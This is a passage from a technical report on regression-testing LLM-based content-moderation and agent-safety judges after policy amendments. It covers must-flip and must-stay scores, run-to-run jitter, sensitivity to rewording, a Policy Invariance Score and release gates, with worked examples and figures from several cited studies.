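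By those labels, 50 logs are must-flip cases and 150 are must-stay cases. All four judges with a breakdown changed more than 50 verdicts, including at least 30% of the must-stay group. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 68% of the must-stay group and 78% of the must-flip group, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 31% and 34%. Gemini 3 Flash separated the two groups best, changing 30% and 50%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the judges followed the general direction of the amendment but were poor at picking out the cases it affected.

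However, the labels do not quite fit the policies, because ASSEBench's annotators followed the benchmark's own strict and lenient standards. Weng and colleagues' strict policy prohibits sharing user data unless the user has authorised that exact recipient. Their lenient policy prohibits it only if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorised it or that it causes significant harm. A log that doesn't mention authorisation could violate the strict policy and be permitted under the lenient one, even if ASSEBench labels it unsafe under both of its standards.

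The 45 to 102 flips on clear logs may therefore be errors, correct responses to a looser rule, or corrections of verdicts that were too harsh under the strict text. Experts would have to label the 200 logs under both tested policies to tell these apart.

The drift towards "safe" is well supported. On 150 logs from another benchmark, ATBench, the four smaller judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts, and with a second policy they changed 45% to 60%, every time in the expected direction. The size of the shift is less stable. When the researchers repeated the original test later, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 48 verdicts instead of 64, and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 124 instead of 141. They note that the providers may have updated the models since the first test, so a must-flip score needs a date as well as a policy version.

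It is unclear why these judges moved so much more than Alloula's. The two studies used different judges, content and starting points. Alloula and colleagues measured movement away from a policy that matched the judges' training, whereas Weng and colleagues compared two policies that push in opposite directions. Strictness alone can't explain the gap, because variant B was a stricter policy too. But variant B required judges to flag harmless information, which probably conflicts more with their training than the lenient policy's instruction to give borderline conduct the benefit of the doubt.

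### Small edits with matched controls

Most amendments change one rule rather than the tone of a whole policy. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested single-rule edits. Jev-Guard is a small, 2-billion-parameter classifier that reviews an AI agent's actions before they take effect. It works down a tree of 73 policies to find the relevant one, then judges the action under it. It has two separate outputs. The choice output is one of the labels listed in the prompt, such as "policy compliant" or "policy violation", and the safety output is either "safe" or "unsafe".

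The researchers kept the model fixed and edited five rules. For each rule, they wrote six target actions whose correct label changes with the edit and six controls whose label stays the same. One rule let an agent send public announcements to company or partner addresses, and the edit restricted them to company addresses. After the edit, emailing an announcement to a partner is a violation, but emailing it to a colleague is still compliant.

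| Output | Targets right | Controls right | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 85% |
| Safety | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 90% |

For the choice output, a target counts only if the verdict was right both before and after the edit. The choice output got every target right for the rules on recipients, publication review and storage region, but only three of six for authorising security work and none of six for data retention. The retention edit cut the maximum storage period from 90 days to 30, but the choice output still labelled a 90-day request compliant.

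The safety output correctly changed to "unsafe" on all six of those requests, but it also rejected all six controls, which asked for 14 days and were legal under both versions. A single total puts the safety output ahead by five points but doesn't show that each output fails on the retention rule in a different way. The control errors were the same before and after the edit, so a comparison with the previous run would also miss them, and only a check against the labels would find them.

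The safety output accepted 90 days when the limit was 90, rejected 90 when the limit was 30, and rejected 14 both times. It may be checking whether the number in the request matches the number in the rule, not which is larger. Cases at 29, 30 and 31 days would help to test this, and experts should write similar boundary cases for any amended limit.

Hu and colleagues also edited the list of categories that the model chooses from, using 24 actions:

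| Edit | Right after the edit |
|---|---|
| None (original categories) | 23 of 24 |
| Add a category | 24 of 24 |
| Rename categories | 20 of 24 |
| Split a category | 20 of 24 |
| Reverse the order of the list | 18 of 24 |
| Merge categories | 16 of 24 |
| Delete a category and name a fallback | 12 of 24 |

The 83% score for splitting a category came entirely from the 20 actions, out of 24, that the split didn't affect. The model mislabelled all four actions that needed the new distinction. In one of them, an agent reads a file called passwords_0.json. The model had correctly labelled this "credential access", but after the researchers split that category into access to password files and access to API tokens, it chose "benign workspace action".

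Renaming a category causes errors because the choice output compares the content with a numerical representation of each label's words, so a new name changes the comparison even if the category means the same.

The researchers also edited the policy tree and checked which policy the model selected for 200 cases. Reordering branches or moving one policy to the top of the tree changed none of its selections. Adding an intermediate level cut correct selections from 190 to 172, and all the new errors were in cybersecurity, where the score fell from 40 to 22 out of 50. An edit that only reorganises a policy may therefore need a full rerun too.

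These are small tests on one small model, with cases the researchers wrote themselves. The 95% interval for the 21 of 30 targets runs from 30% to 100% when it accounts for there being only five rules. The test shows how a total can mislead, but not how often judges in general miss a new limit.

### Rewriting the policy text

When must-flip cases fail, the easiest fix is usually to make the amended clause more explicit. Small wording changes may not be enough. When Weng and colleagues changed only "must not" to "should avoid", the flip rate exceeded jitter by at most about 6 percentage points, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was below jitter. The lenient policy, which also stated what counts as a serious breach and what to do when in doubt, changed far more verdicts. The two tests started from different texts, so they can't isolate the effect of stating the default, but they do suggest that the amendment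 should spell out the outcome.

For the medicines policy, a writer might add that an offer is a violation even if the user asks for nothing in return, and that an advertisement is exempt only if it shows a valid licence. Such additions may also settle cases that experts had marked as undecided, and the experts then need to relabel those cases.

Explaining a term helps if the judge didn't learn it in training. In another of Alloula and colleagues' experiments, short explanations of slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations made no consistent difference on the multilingual requests, whose terms most judges had probably learned in training. Defining a new nickname for a sleeping tablet can help a judge interpret a request, but it may not make the judge flag content it was trained to pass.

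Worked examples in the prompt probably have a stronger effect, since recorded outcomes shifted decisions in the study of retrieved past cases. That study measured how much examples change verdicts, not whether they teach a new rule. If the prompt gives "spare inhaler, free" as a violation, a judge may flag every post about inhalers. The examples should come in pairs, one that violates the amended policy and one that doesn't, and the must-flip score should be calculated from cases about other medicines.

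### Changing the label names

A team can easily try neutral labels by replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2 and using a script to convert the answers back. Alloula and colleagues removed safety language from the whole prompt, so changing only the final answer format may do less. Performance mostly improved in their tests but fell to chance in one case, and nobody can tell in advance which result a particular policy will produce. The change also affects every clause, so the team needs to rerun the must-stay cases.

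Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information in its prompt. This matters most when the judge reads content from people who want to evade it.

### Replacing or retraining the judge

Some judges follow altered policies better than others. In Alloula and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Judges that adapted to variant A also tended to adapt to variant B, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. Steerability was not reliably linked to accuracy under the standard policy, so a team that picks the judge with the highest agreement on its current golden set may get one that adapts poorly to the next amendment. The study covered models released between 2024 and early 2026, so newer ones need their own test.

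A high flip rate is a poor reason to choose a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most responsive judge in Weng and colleagues' main test, but it also changed the most verdicts on logs whose human labels agreed. The must-flip score should be reported with the result on must-stay cases, as in the Jev-Guard test.

Training a judge on many different policies is a slower remedy. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. Language models then wrote requests that break each rule and closely matched requests that comply. The researchers trained BabelGuard on this material. Its 7-billion-parameter version accepts rules from the user and reports whether the content breaks any of them, which ones and why. Compared with 11 other safety classifiers, this version had the highest F1 score on the BabelSafe test and the highest average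 F1 on six existing multilingual benchmarks.

The test questions come from the same body of rules as the training data, so a high score is weak evidence that the judge will follow a newly written rule. Five language models labelled each item under the relevant rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time on average. If the five models share priors from training, some labels may also reflect those priors rather than the rule, although this is less likely for a question about a single rule than for one about a whole policy.

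The other studies give mixed evidence on whether training on written policies helps a judge follow an amendment. On the ball sports test, Llama Guard and Nemotron, which learned from fixed sets of hazard categories, did much worse than the other judges. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to label content under written policies, did not have this difficulty. But Jev-Guard was trained on almost 378,000 records covering laws, platform rules, privacy and cybersecurity, and its choice output still missed the new retention limit every time. A team that trains its own judge can measure the benefit of this training by withholding the latest amendment from the training data and testing on it.

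### Correcting the verdict outside the judge

If a judge interprets the content correctly but doesn't apply the new rule, the team can have it report only the facts of the case and use a short program to turn them into a verdict, just as a rule can derive labels for the golden set. The team then implements an amendment by changing the program, so the new rule no longer has to override the judge's learned standard of what is safe.

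This works best in cases like the retention failure, where the agent's request contains the number of days. One line of code comparing that number with 30 would have got all six targets and all six controls right. Jev-Guard already uses code of this kind to decide whether an action may go ahead. Its explicit rules about authorised scope override the model's judgement and add about 0.01 milliseconds to a review that averages 240 milliseconds.

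Most moderation rules depend on facts that somebody has to interpret, as with the borrowed adrenaline pen. If the judge misinterprets those facts, the error carries over into its verdict. Such errors are common. Even under the standard policy, Alloula and colleagues' judges averaged only 67% balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests.

If an older classifier returns only a risk score, a team can move the cut-off above which it flags content. A single move can add flags or remove them, but not both, so it can't implement the medicines amendment, which prohibits free offers from private users and permits sales by licensed pharmacies.

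## Testing whether the other verdicts stay the same

In the medicines example, the new prompt gained 31 correct verdicts on must-flip cases. The operator also has to know how it affected the verdicts on every other post. The **must-stay score** is the share of must-stay cases on which the judge, working from the new policy, returns the label both policies assign. The judge got 320 of the 340 must-stay cases right with the old prompt and 304 with the new one, so the score fell from 94% to 89%.

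The fall of 16 cases is a net figure. The labels are the same under both policies and there are only two possible verdicts, so every flip on a must-stay case either breaks a correct verdict or repairs a wrong one. The 340 cases might divide like this:

| | Right with the new prompt | Wrong with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the old prompt | 298 | 22 |
| Wrong with the old prompt | 6 | 14 |

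Of the 28 verdicts that flipped here, six corrected earlier errors and 22 introduced new ones. The corrections don't help the users affected by the new errors. The 14 cases that were wrong both times also count against the score, as Jev-Guard's errors on its controls do.

A judge can also get a high must-stay score by ignoring the policy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations. It kept each conversation and reply fixed and used a language model to rewrite the grading criterion to mean the opposite, so a judge that used the criterion should have reversed every verdict. Verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some rewritten criteria may have been faulty, since people checked them only informally, but that can't explain much of such a wide gap.

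### Three causes of an unwanted flip

A verdict can flip because of jitter, even when nobody has edited the prompt. It can flip because the judge is sensitive to wording, when the text has changed but the rules mean the same. It can also flip because of overreach, when the judge applies a new clause to content outside its scope, for example by flagging a question about storing amoxicillin after the platform bans free offers of medicine. Better drafting may fix overreach but won't fix jitter, so a team needs to know which one is causing the flips.

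Three runs on the must-stay cases can separate the causes:

1. **Run the old prompt again, unchanged.** Any flips are jitter.
2. **Run the old policy in new words.** This version should contain every incidental change in the release, such as the tidied clause M3 and any new layout, but not the amendment. Flips beyond the jitter rate come from the wording.
3. **Run the amended policy.** Flips beyond those in the second run come from the amendment.

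In the medicines example, roughly 60 of the must-stay cases mention medicines. The flips, each counted against the first run of the old prompt, might look like this:

| Run | Medicines (60 cases) | Everything else (280 cases) | All 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt again | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Old policy, reworded | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Amended policy | 17 | 11 | 28 |

The amendment adds 14 flips to those from the rewording, all on posts about medicines, as we would expect from overreach. If the 14 had also been spread over threats and spam, it would be more likely that the extra text had disturbed how the judge applies the whole policy. The team could check whether extra text alone causes flips by adding a clause to the old policy that is about as long as the amendment and covers a subject none of the cases touch.

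The subtraction is only approximate. A single rewording may change unusually few or many verdicts, so testing several is better, and a difference of seven cases could easily be chance. The flips from separate causes also don't necessarily sum to the total, because a case that would flip for two reasons still flips only once.

### Jitter at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word and so give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice its answers sometimes differ. One suspected cause is rounding errors that vary with how a server groups requests.

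Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on an identical prompt at temperature zero and measured jitter, the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. When the verdicts on a log split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. Jitter ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, which corresponds to split verdicts on about two of 200 logs for Claude Haiku and about 51 of 500 for GPT-5.4-mini.

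Judges of answer quality show a similar range. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on standard comparisons of chatbot answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from one run to another, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, the rate was 4.9%, and all of the flips came from about 12% of the comparisons. Two runs disagreed on those comparisons about 40% of the time. The same models still ranked at the top in all ten runs because the flips largely cancelled out.

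Judges change their verdicts more often at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), raising the temperature from zero to one increased the flip rate from 2.8% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.9% to 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at one.

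Some tests have found no jitter. *CLEV* (2025) had a GPT model mark each of 100 answers as true or false five times, and each answer got the same verdict every time, although the explanations varied. A judge that changes its verdict on up to about 3% of such answers could still produce this result. Marking a factual answer is also probably easier than applying a safety policy to a borderline post.

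### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Weng and colleagues define the excess flip rate for a rewrite T as

Δ(T) = P_flip(T) − P_jitter

where P_flip(T) is the flip rate when T replaces the original policy and P_jitter is the jitter rate. Their main experiment applied this to 500 agent logs, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other judges took subsets of 200 to 300. The base policy had six criteria, covering matters such as fraud and sharing user data without authorisation.

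A language model that was not among the judges wrote the rewrites. Three of the five types were meant to preserve the policy's meaning. For the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", they looked like this:

| Rewrite | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Sentence structure | Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorisation has been verified |
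| Vocabulary | Words of the same force | The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent |
| Exception placement | The exception comes first | Sharing is acceptable after verified authorisation, and a violation without it |

Three annotators then compared 500 pairs of original and rewritten policies, working independently. They rated each pair on six questions:

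- Does the rule have the same force ("must" or "should")?
- Does it cover the same behaviour?
- Does it have the same exceptions?
- Does the burden of proof fall on the same party?
- Is the default verdict the same when the facts are uncertain?
- Does the rule imply the same threshold of risk?

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators answered yes to all six questions. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed. The annotators judged only 30% of the other two types, which deliberately shift the policy's force or framing, to be equivalent, so they weren't approving everything.

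The excess flip rates, in percentage points, were:

| Judge | Logs | Jitter | Syntax | Vocabulary | Exception placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

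GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts under a typical rewrite, but nearly all of those flips were jitter. Without the correction for jitter, it would look like one of the least stable judges.

Moving the exceptions to the front changed DeepSeek's verdicts on 9.1 percentage points more logs than jitter did (95% interval 3.2 to 14.6), or about 18 more logs in 200. Changing the syntax had a larger effect on Gemini, 10.4 points, but the effect was only 2.1 points when Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment. The effect of exception placement held up in the repeat, at 9.5 points for DeepSeek and 5.7 for Claude Haiku, so it is the better-supported finding. Averaged over the three rewrites, the effects are modest, and only Gemini's exceeded 5 points, the level Weng and colleagues had set in advance as large enough to matter in practice.

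In one such flip, the log showed an agent republishing public-health material from a website, which human annotators labelled safe under both the strict and the lenient standard. DeepSeek also labelled it safe in all three runs of the original policy and again after the syntax rewrite. After the other two rewrites it returned "unsafe", and its explanation now cited the website's copyright notice and the lack of authorisation. Weng and colleagues suspect that certain phrases make the judge look for certain kinds of violation, but they didn't test this.

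The rewrites may not be equivalent. "Consent" differs slightly from "authorisation", for example, since a company can authorise a disclosure that the person concerned never agreed to. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that even reordering a rubric's items effectively creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability check. Weng and colleagues reply that a judge should apply the whole policy whatever its order. An operator doesn't have to settle this, because if experts would label the cases the same way under both texts, the flipped verdicts are unwanted whatever caused them.

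### Wording effects in other kinds of judging

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, used the same subtraction on a larger scale. They gave 25 judges 880 items with two wordings of the instruction and ran each wording twice. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss met the threshold they had declared for a meaningful effect. The loss was greatest when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, at about three times the loss on the next most affected task. Rewording may therefore affect safety judges that give a yes-or-no verdict less than those that assign a severity level.

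Their warning about the subtraction applies to any team that uses it. If a judge often disagrees with itself, a change in wording can't reduce its agreement much further, so noise can hide its sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items. All the judges in Weng's main experiment meet that threshold.

A smaller bias comes from the choice of reference. Suppose a judge returns "unsafe" on a log 90% of the time. Two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three runs only about 12% of the time. If a team counts flips against a majority verdict and then subtracts the disagreement between single runs, it will get about −6 points for a rewrite that had no effect. Weng and colleagues describe the majority of three runs as each log's reference verdict, which may partly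 explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's rates fall below zero.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested judges with software from the RAND Corporation that keeps the rubric fixed and alters the response under review, for example by paraphrasing it or adding blank lines. They describe four judges as robust on two safety benchmarks, but on one of them, HarmBench, the judges matched the expected label only 61% to 74% of the time on average. Most tests used about ten samples, so a single verdict could move a score by about ten percentage points.

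The harness also scores its test of identical reruns by agreement with the expected label. A judge that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail, so the 68% average on HarmBench doesn't isolate run-to-run variation. The harness's results do suggest that a regression suite should keep the layout of the content constant. Extra spaces or blank lines cut the HarmBench averages to between 50% and 62%, compared with 72% for paraphrases, although paraphrases lowered agreement more on the other safety benchmark.

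Some judge designs seem less sensitive to rewording. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that converts a rubric into a fixed scoring specification, then adjusts the resulting scores. These scores were largely stable when the rubric was paraphrased or its criteria were reversed in order, whereas scores from methods that put the raw rubric in the prompt tended to shift more. The advantage was smaller for short, simple rubrics. The method was tested on judging writing quality, and a safety policy full of exceptions may be harder to convert without losing part of its meaning.

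### Version numbers and review notes

A policy document often has a header with a version number and a review date, and it is easy to paste that into the prompt with the rules. Weng and colleagues tested the effect by adding a line such as "v2.3, reviewed Q4 2025" and a log entry to an otherwise unchanged policy. Each judge read 200 logs:

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe |
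|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 (10.5%) | 16 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 (5.0%) | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 (3.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 (2.5%) | 3 | 2 |

These raw flip rates include jitter. DeepSeek's 5.0% is the same as its jitter rate in the main experiment, and subtracting jitter would leave GPT-5.4-mini with an excess of about 4 points, not 10.5. Jitter is less likely to explain the direction of the flips, because it should push verdicts about equally both ways, and 35 of the 43 changes were towards "unsafe". The metadata may make a policy look more official and therefore stricter.

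The notes don't help the judge, so the simplest option is to leave them out. The suite still has to record which policy version each run used, but it can store that outside the prompt.

### Clear cases, ambiguous cases and the Policy Invariance Score

If two human standards disagree about a log, a judge may flip its verdict only because the log is difficult. Weng and colleagues call a flip "unreasonable" if it occurs on a clear log after a rewrite that the annotators certified as equivalent. Between 18% and 43% of the four smaller judges' flips were unreasonable, or 15% to 34% with exception placement left out.

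The **Policy Invariance Score** combines this share with two other measurements:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − R) + 0.3 × U))

E is the average excess flip rate for the three equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of flips in the expected direction when a lenient policy replaces a strict one, and U is the unreasonable share of flips. A perfect judge scores 1. Below 0.4 the label is "unreliable", from 0.4 to 0.6 "fragile", from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", and above that "robust". The last column below recalculates each score without the U term:

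| Judge | E | R | U | Score | Without U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.99 | 18% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1.00 | 31% | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 1.00 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 1.00 | 29% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 1.00 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Without U, all five judges would be rated "robust". The formula gives E the largest weight, but E is a few per cent and U is tens of per cent, so U accounts for most of every deduction.

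U is the share of a judge's flips that are unreasonable, so it doesn't measure how often the judge makes unreasonable errors. In the sets of 200 logs, 100 of the 150 from ASSEBench were clear, and three of the five rewrites were certified. If flips fell on logs and rewrites at random, 100/150 × 3/5, or 40%, of them would count as unreasonable. For GPT-5.4-mini, which had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous logs, the figure would be 30%. Only DeepSeek's share is higher than expected by chance.

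This explains the odd result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge. It had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable, and Weng and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the failure. But jitter alone could produce that 31%. A judge that ignored wording and whose few random flips were spread evenly would score 0.40 whether it flipped one verdict in a thousand or one in twenty.

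The excess flip rate on clear logs alone is better evidence for the same concern. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. Each is statistically significant, so wording does change some of the smaller judges' verdicts on clear logs.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of the costs and that nobody has calibrated them against real outcomes. They drew 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four smaller judges with nearly all of them. The winner therefore hardly depends on the weights, but this test can't show whether U belongs in the formula. They also chose the factor of 5, so that the worst score would be near zero. That score is 0.03, for Gemini when every reply that the software couldn't read counts as a flip. Weng and colleagues stress that 0.70 is more than 20 times 0.03,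 but with a factor of 4 the two scores would be 0.76 and 0.22, a ratio of about 3.

The more useful proposal is the **Judge Card**, a standard report that lists the components separately. It names the judge model and its version, the audit date, the policy, the test logs, the temperature, the output format and the number of reruns. It also gives the jitter rate, the excess flip rate for each rewrite with its interval, the flips in each direction and the number of unreadable replies. Even a team that ignores the combined score can learn from the card whether its judge has a problem with exceptions.

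### The same judge under another policy

Weng and colleagues also wrote a second base policy, organised around ASSEBench's own risk categories, and repeated the procedure with 750 new certified rewrites on 150 logs. The judges changed places:

| Judge | Jitter, first policy | Jitter, second policy | Excess flips, first policy | Excess flips, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 8.0% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
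| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive to rewording to the most sensitive. DeepSeek's Policy Invariance Score rose from 0.28, the lowest apart from Gemini's worst case, to 0.66, the highest. Claude Haiku's jitter was ten times higher, although jitter might seem to depend only on the model and its servers. Some of the change may be due to time, since Claude Haiku's jitter under the first policy was 2.3% in the later repeat. Either way, a platform can't use a published ranking to predict which judge will be stable on its own rules, and the only informative test uses the policy that the platform will deploy.

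Real policies are also longer than either of these. Weng and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings apply to policies with hundreds of clauses, where certifying each rewrite would take annotators far more time. Their tests cover English policies, whole logs and two-way verdicts.

### When a new clause disturbs the old ones

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from Peking University and Tencent, tested whether a judge's verdict on one criterion changes when the prompt includes others. The judges marked medical conversations against checklists, first with a separate call for each criterion and then with the whole list at once. For Qwen3-32B, the two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria. All the verdicts on a conversation matched only 36% of the time, which is about what one would expect if a checklist has up to ten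 items and each has a one-in-nine chance of changing. Random variation between runs can't explain these differences, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a run.

Training models to give the same verdicts on a full list as on single criteria reduced the effect. On the medical conversations, it helped the smaller models but not Qwen3-32B, whose agreement was 88% afterwards.

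For some teams, a cheaper remedy is to judge each clause in its own call. An edit to the medicines clause can't alter a verdict on threats, because the two clauses are never in the same call, so the must-stay test for the other clauses only has to check for jitter. This takes one call per clause instead of one per post. Clauses that depend on each other have to stay together, so the pharmacy exemption would go in the same call as the ban it modifies.

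If the whole policy has to go in one prompt, the amendment should change as little of the text as possible. The exemption M2 can go directly after M1, with the wording and order of the other clauses unchanged. Moving all the policy's exemptions into a new section at the top would repeat the edit that caused the most trouble for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku. The evidence for this advice is indirect, since Weng and colleagues moved existing exceptions and didn't test where to put a new one.

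### Setting up the reruns

Three runs per case are enough to estimate the average jitter. When Weng and colleagues doubled the number to six, the estimates changed by at most 0.4 points. It takes more runs to identify the cases on which a judge's verdict varies. If a judge gives one verdict 80% of the time, three runs will all agree 52% of the time, five runs 33% and ten runs 11%. Ayyagari recommends at least five. These cases are worth showing to the policy's writers, because the policy may not clearly cover some of them.

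The must-stay score should be the average over the runs. Taking the majority verdict of five runs would remove most of the jitter from the score, but users of a live judge are exposed to all of that jitter because the judge usually runs only once per post. The majority verdict is still useful for finding which cases the amendment has really changed.

Old and new prompts should run on the same day, preferably with their calls interleaved, in case the provider updates the model between runs.

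The output format needs to stay fixed as well. In Weng's experiment, Gemini returned unreadable replies on 153 of 735 rewritten prompts, and counting those as flips raised its excess rate from 7.6% to 26.6%. Ayyagari found that about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable, and nearly eliminated the problem by having the provider's software force every reply into a set structure. The team should report the number of any remaining unreadable replies separately, because a dropped case can otherwise be mistaken for a stable one.

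Using several judges may reduce the flips that remain. Weng and colleagues found that different judges flipped on largely different logs, with an overlap below 20% for every pair. If three judges each flip 5% of clear cases independently, a majority vote flips at most 0.75% of them, though real judges' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The vote also triples the cost of every verdict, so it suits a safety evaluation with a few thousand logs better than a platform with millions of posts a day.

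## Deciding whether a new policy or prompt can go live

After a rerun, someone has to decide whether the new prompt goes live. They can make part of that decision in advance by setting a **gate**, a rule for which suite results block a release. The gate can be a minimum overall score for the judge, or separate limits for must-flip and must-stay cases.

### One score or two

Tian and colleagues hold that the overall score against the new labels is enough to detect regressions. On the 380 decided cases in the medicines example, that score barely distinguishes these three judges:

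| Judge | Must-flip cases right (of 40) | Must-stay cases right (of 340) | Overall (of 380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the amendment | 0 | 340 | 340 (89.5%) |
| Over-applies the amendment | 40 | 300 | 340 (89.5%) |
| The new prompt from the earlier sections | 35 | 304 | 339 (89.2%) |

The judge that ignores the amendment still enforces the old policy. The judge that over-applies it gets 40 unaffected posts wrong, perhaps by flagging everything that mentions medicine. The first needs a more forceful amendment and the second a narrower one, so a team that saw only the 89.5% score wouldn't know which way to edit the text.

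The old prompt got 4 must-flip cases right, so a new prompt can gain up to 36 there and break as many must-stay verdicts, more than one in ten, without lowering the total. More verdicts can break this way when the amendment is larger. Xiaohongshu's revision changed a fifth of the labels, so a judge that switched perfectly from the old rules to the new ones on those posts could break a quarter of its verdicts on the rest without changing its total.

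A more refined single measure doesn't solve the problem. Pinterest also calculates **informedness**, which is the share of violations caught minus the share of permitted posts flagged. Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to their pairs. In the medicines example, the judge that ignores the amendment has an informedness of 0.78, and the one that over-applies it has 0.81 if all its errors are wrongful flags.

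Pinterest's claim holds up better if the team compares the new total with the old prompt's score on the *old* labels, which was 356 of 380, or 93.7%. All three judges in the table score lower than that, so the team would know that something was wrong. But it might think the lower score came from the new policy being harder to apply, and it still wouldn't know which verdicts to look at.

Commey's measurements on small language models show the same effect in real data. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on three suites of 30 cases each. The suites covered extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. These are the numbers of cases that Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, passed with three of the prompts:

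| Prompt | Data extraction | Document questions | Instructions | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Baseline plus generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Baseline plus full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |

The generic rules barely changed the total number of passes, but passes on document questions fell from 26 to 9. The full prompt raised the total by 15, but passes on document questions fell by ten. The models weren't acting as safety judges, and many of the cases came from templates, but a safety team that looks only at its total would run the same risk of missing a drop in one category.

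The overall score is still useful because it counts every error, and someone whose post the judge wrongly removes is equally affected whether the rule is old or new. It also allows a fair comparison with human reviewers or judges that never worked under the old policy. It doesn't depend on the old labels, so mistakes in sorting the cases can't distort it. If the new policy only rewords the old one, there are no must-flip cases, so the overall score equals the must-stay score. A team can report the overall score while basing the release decision on the must-flip and must-stay scores.

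### What a perfect score proves

Separate scores use fewer cases, so each is less certain. Suppose a judge gets all *n* cases in a group right. If its true failure rate on such content is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

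| Group in the medicines example | Cases, all right | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Newly permitted posts | 16 | 17% |
| Newly prohibited posts | 24 | 12% |
| All must-flip cases | 40 | 7.2% |
| All must-stay cases | 340 | 0.9% |

A judge that gets all 40 must-flip cases right could still fail on one such post in 14. To lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 5% in each direction, the team would need a perfect score on about 60 newly prohibited posts and 60 newly permitted ones.

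These bounds apply to content like the golden set's, not to live traffic. They are also a little optimistic, because two near-identical posts from the same boundary pair provide less information than two unrelated posts.

### Telling a regression from jitter

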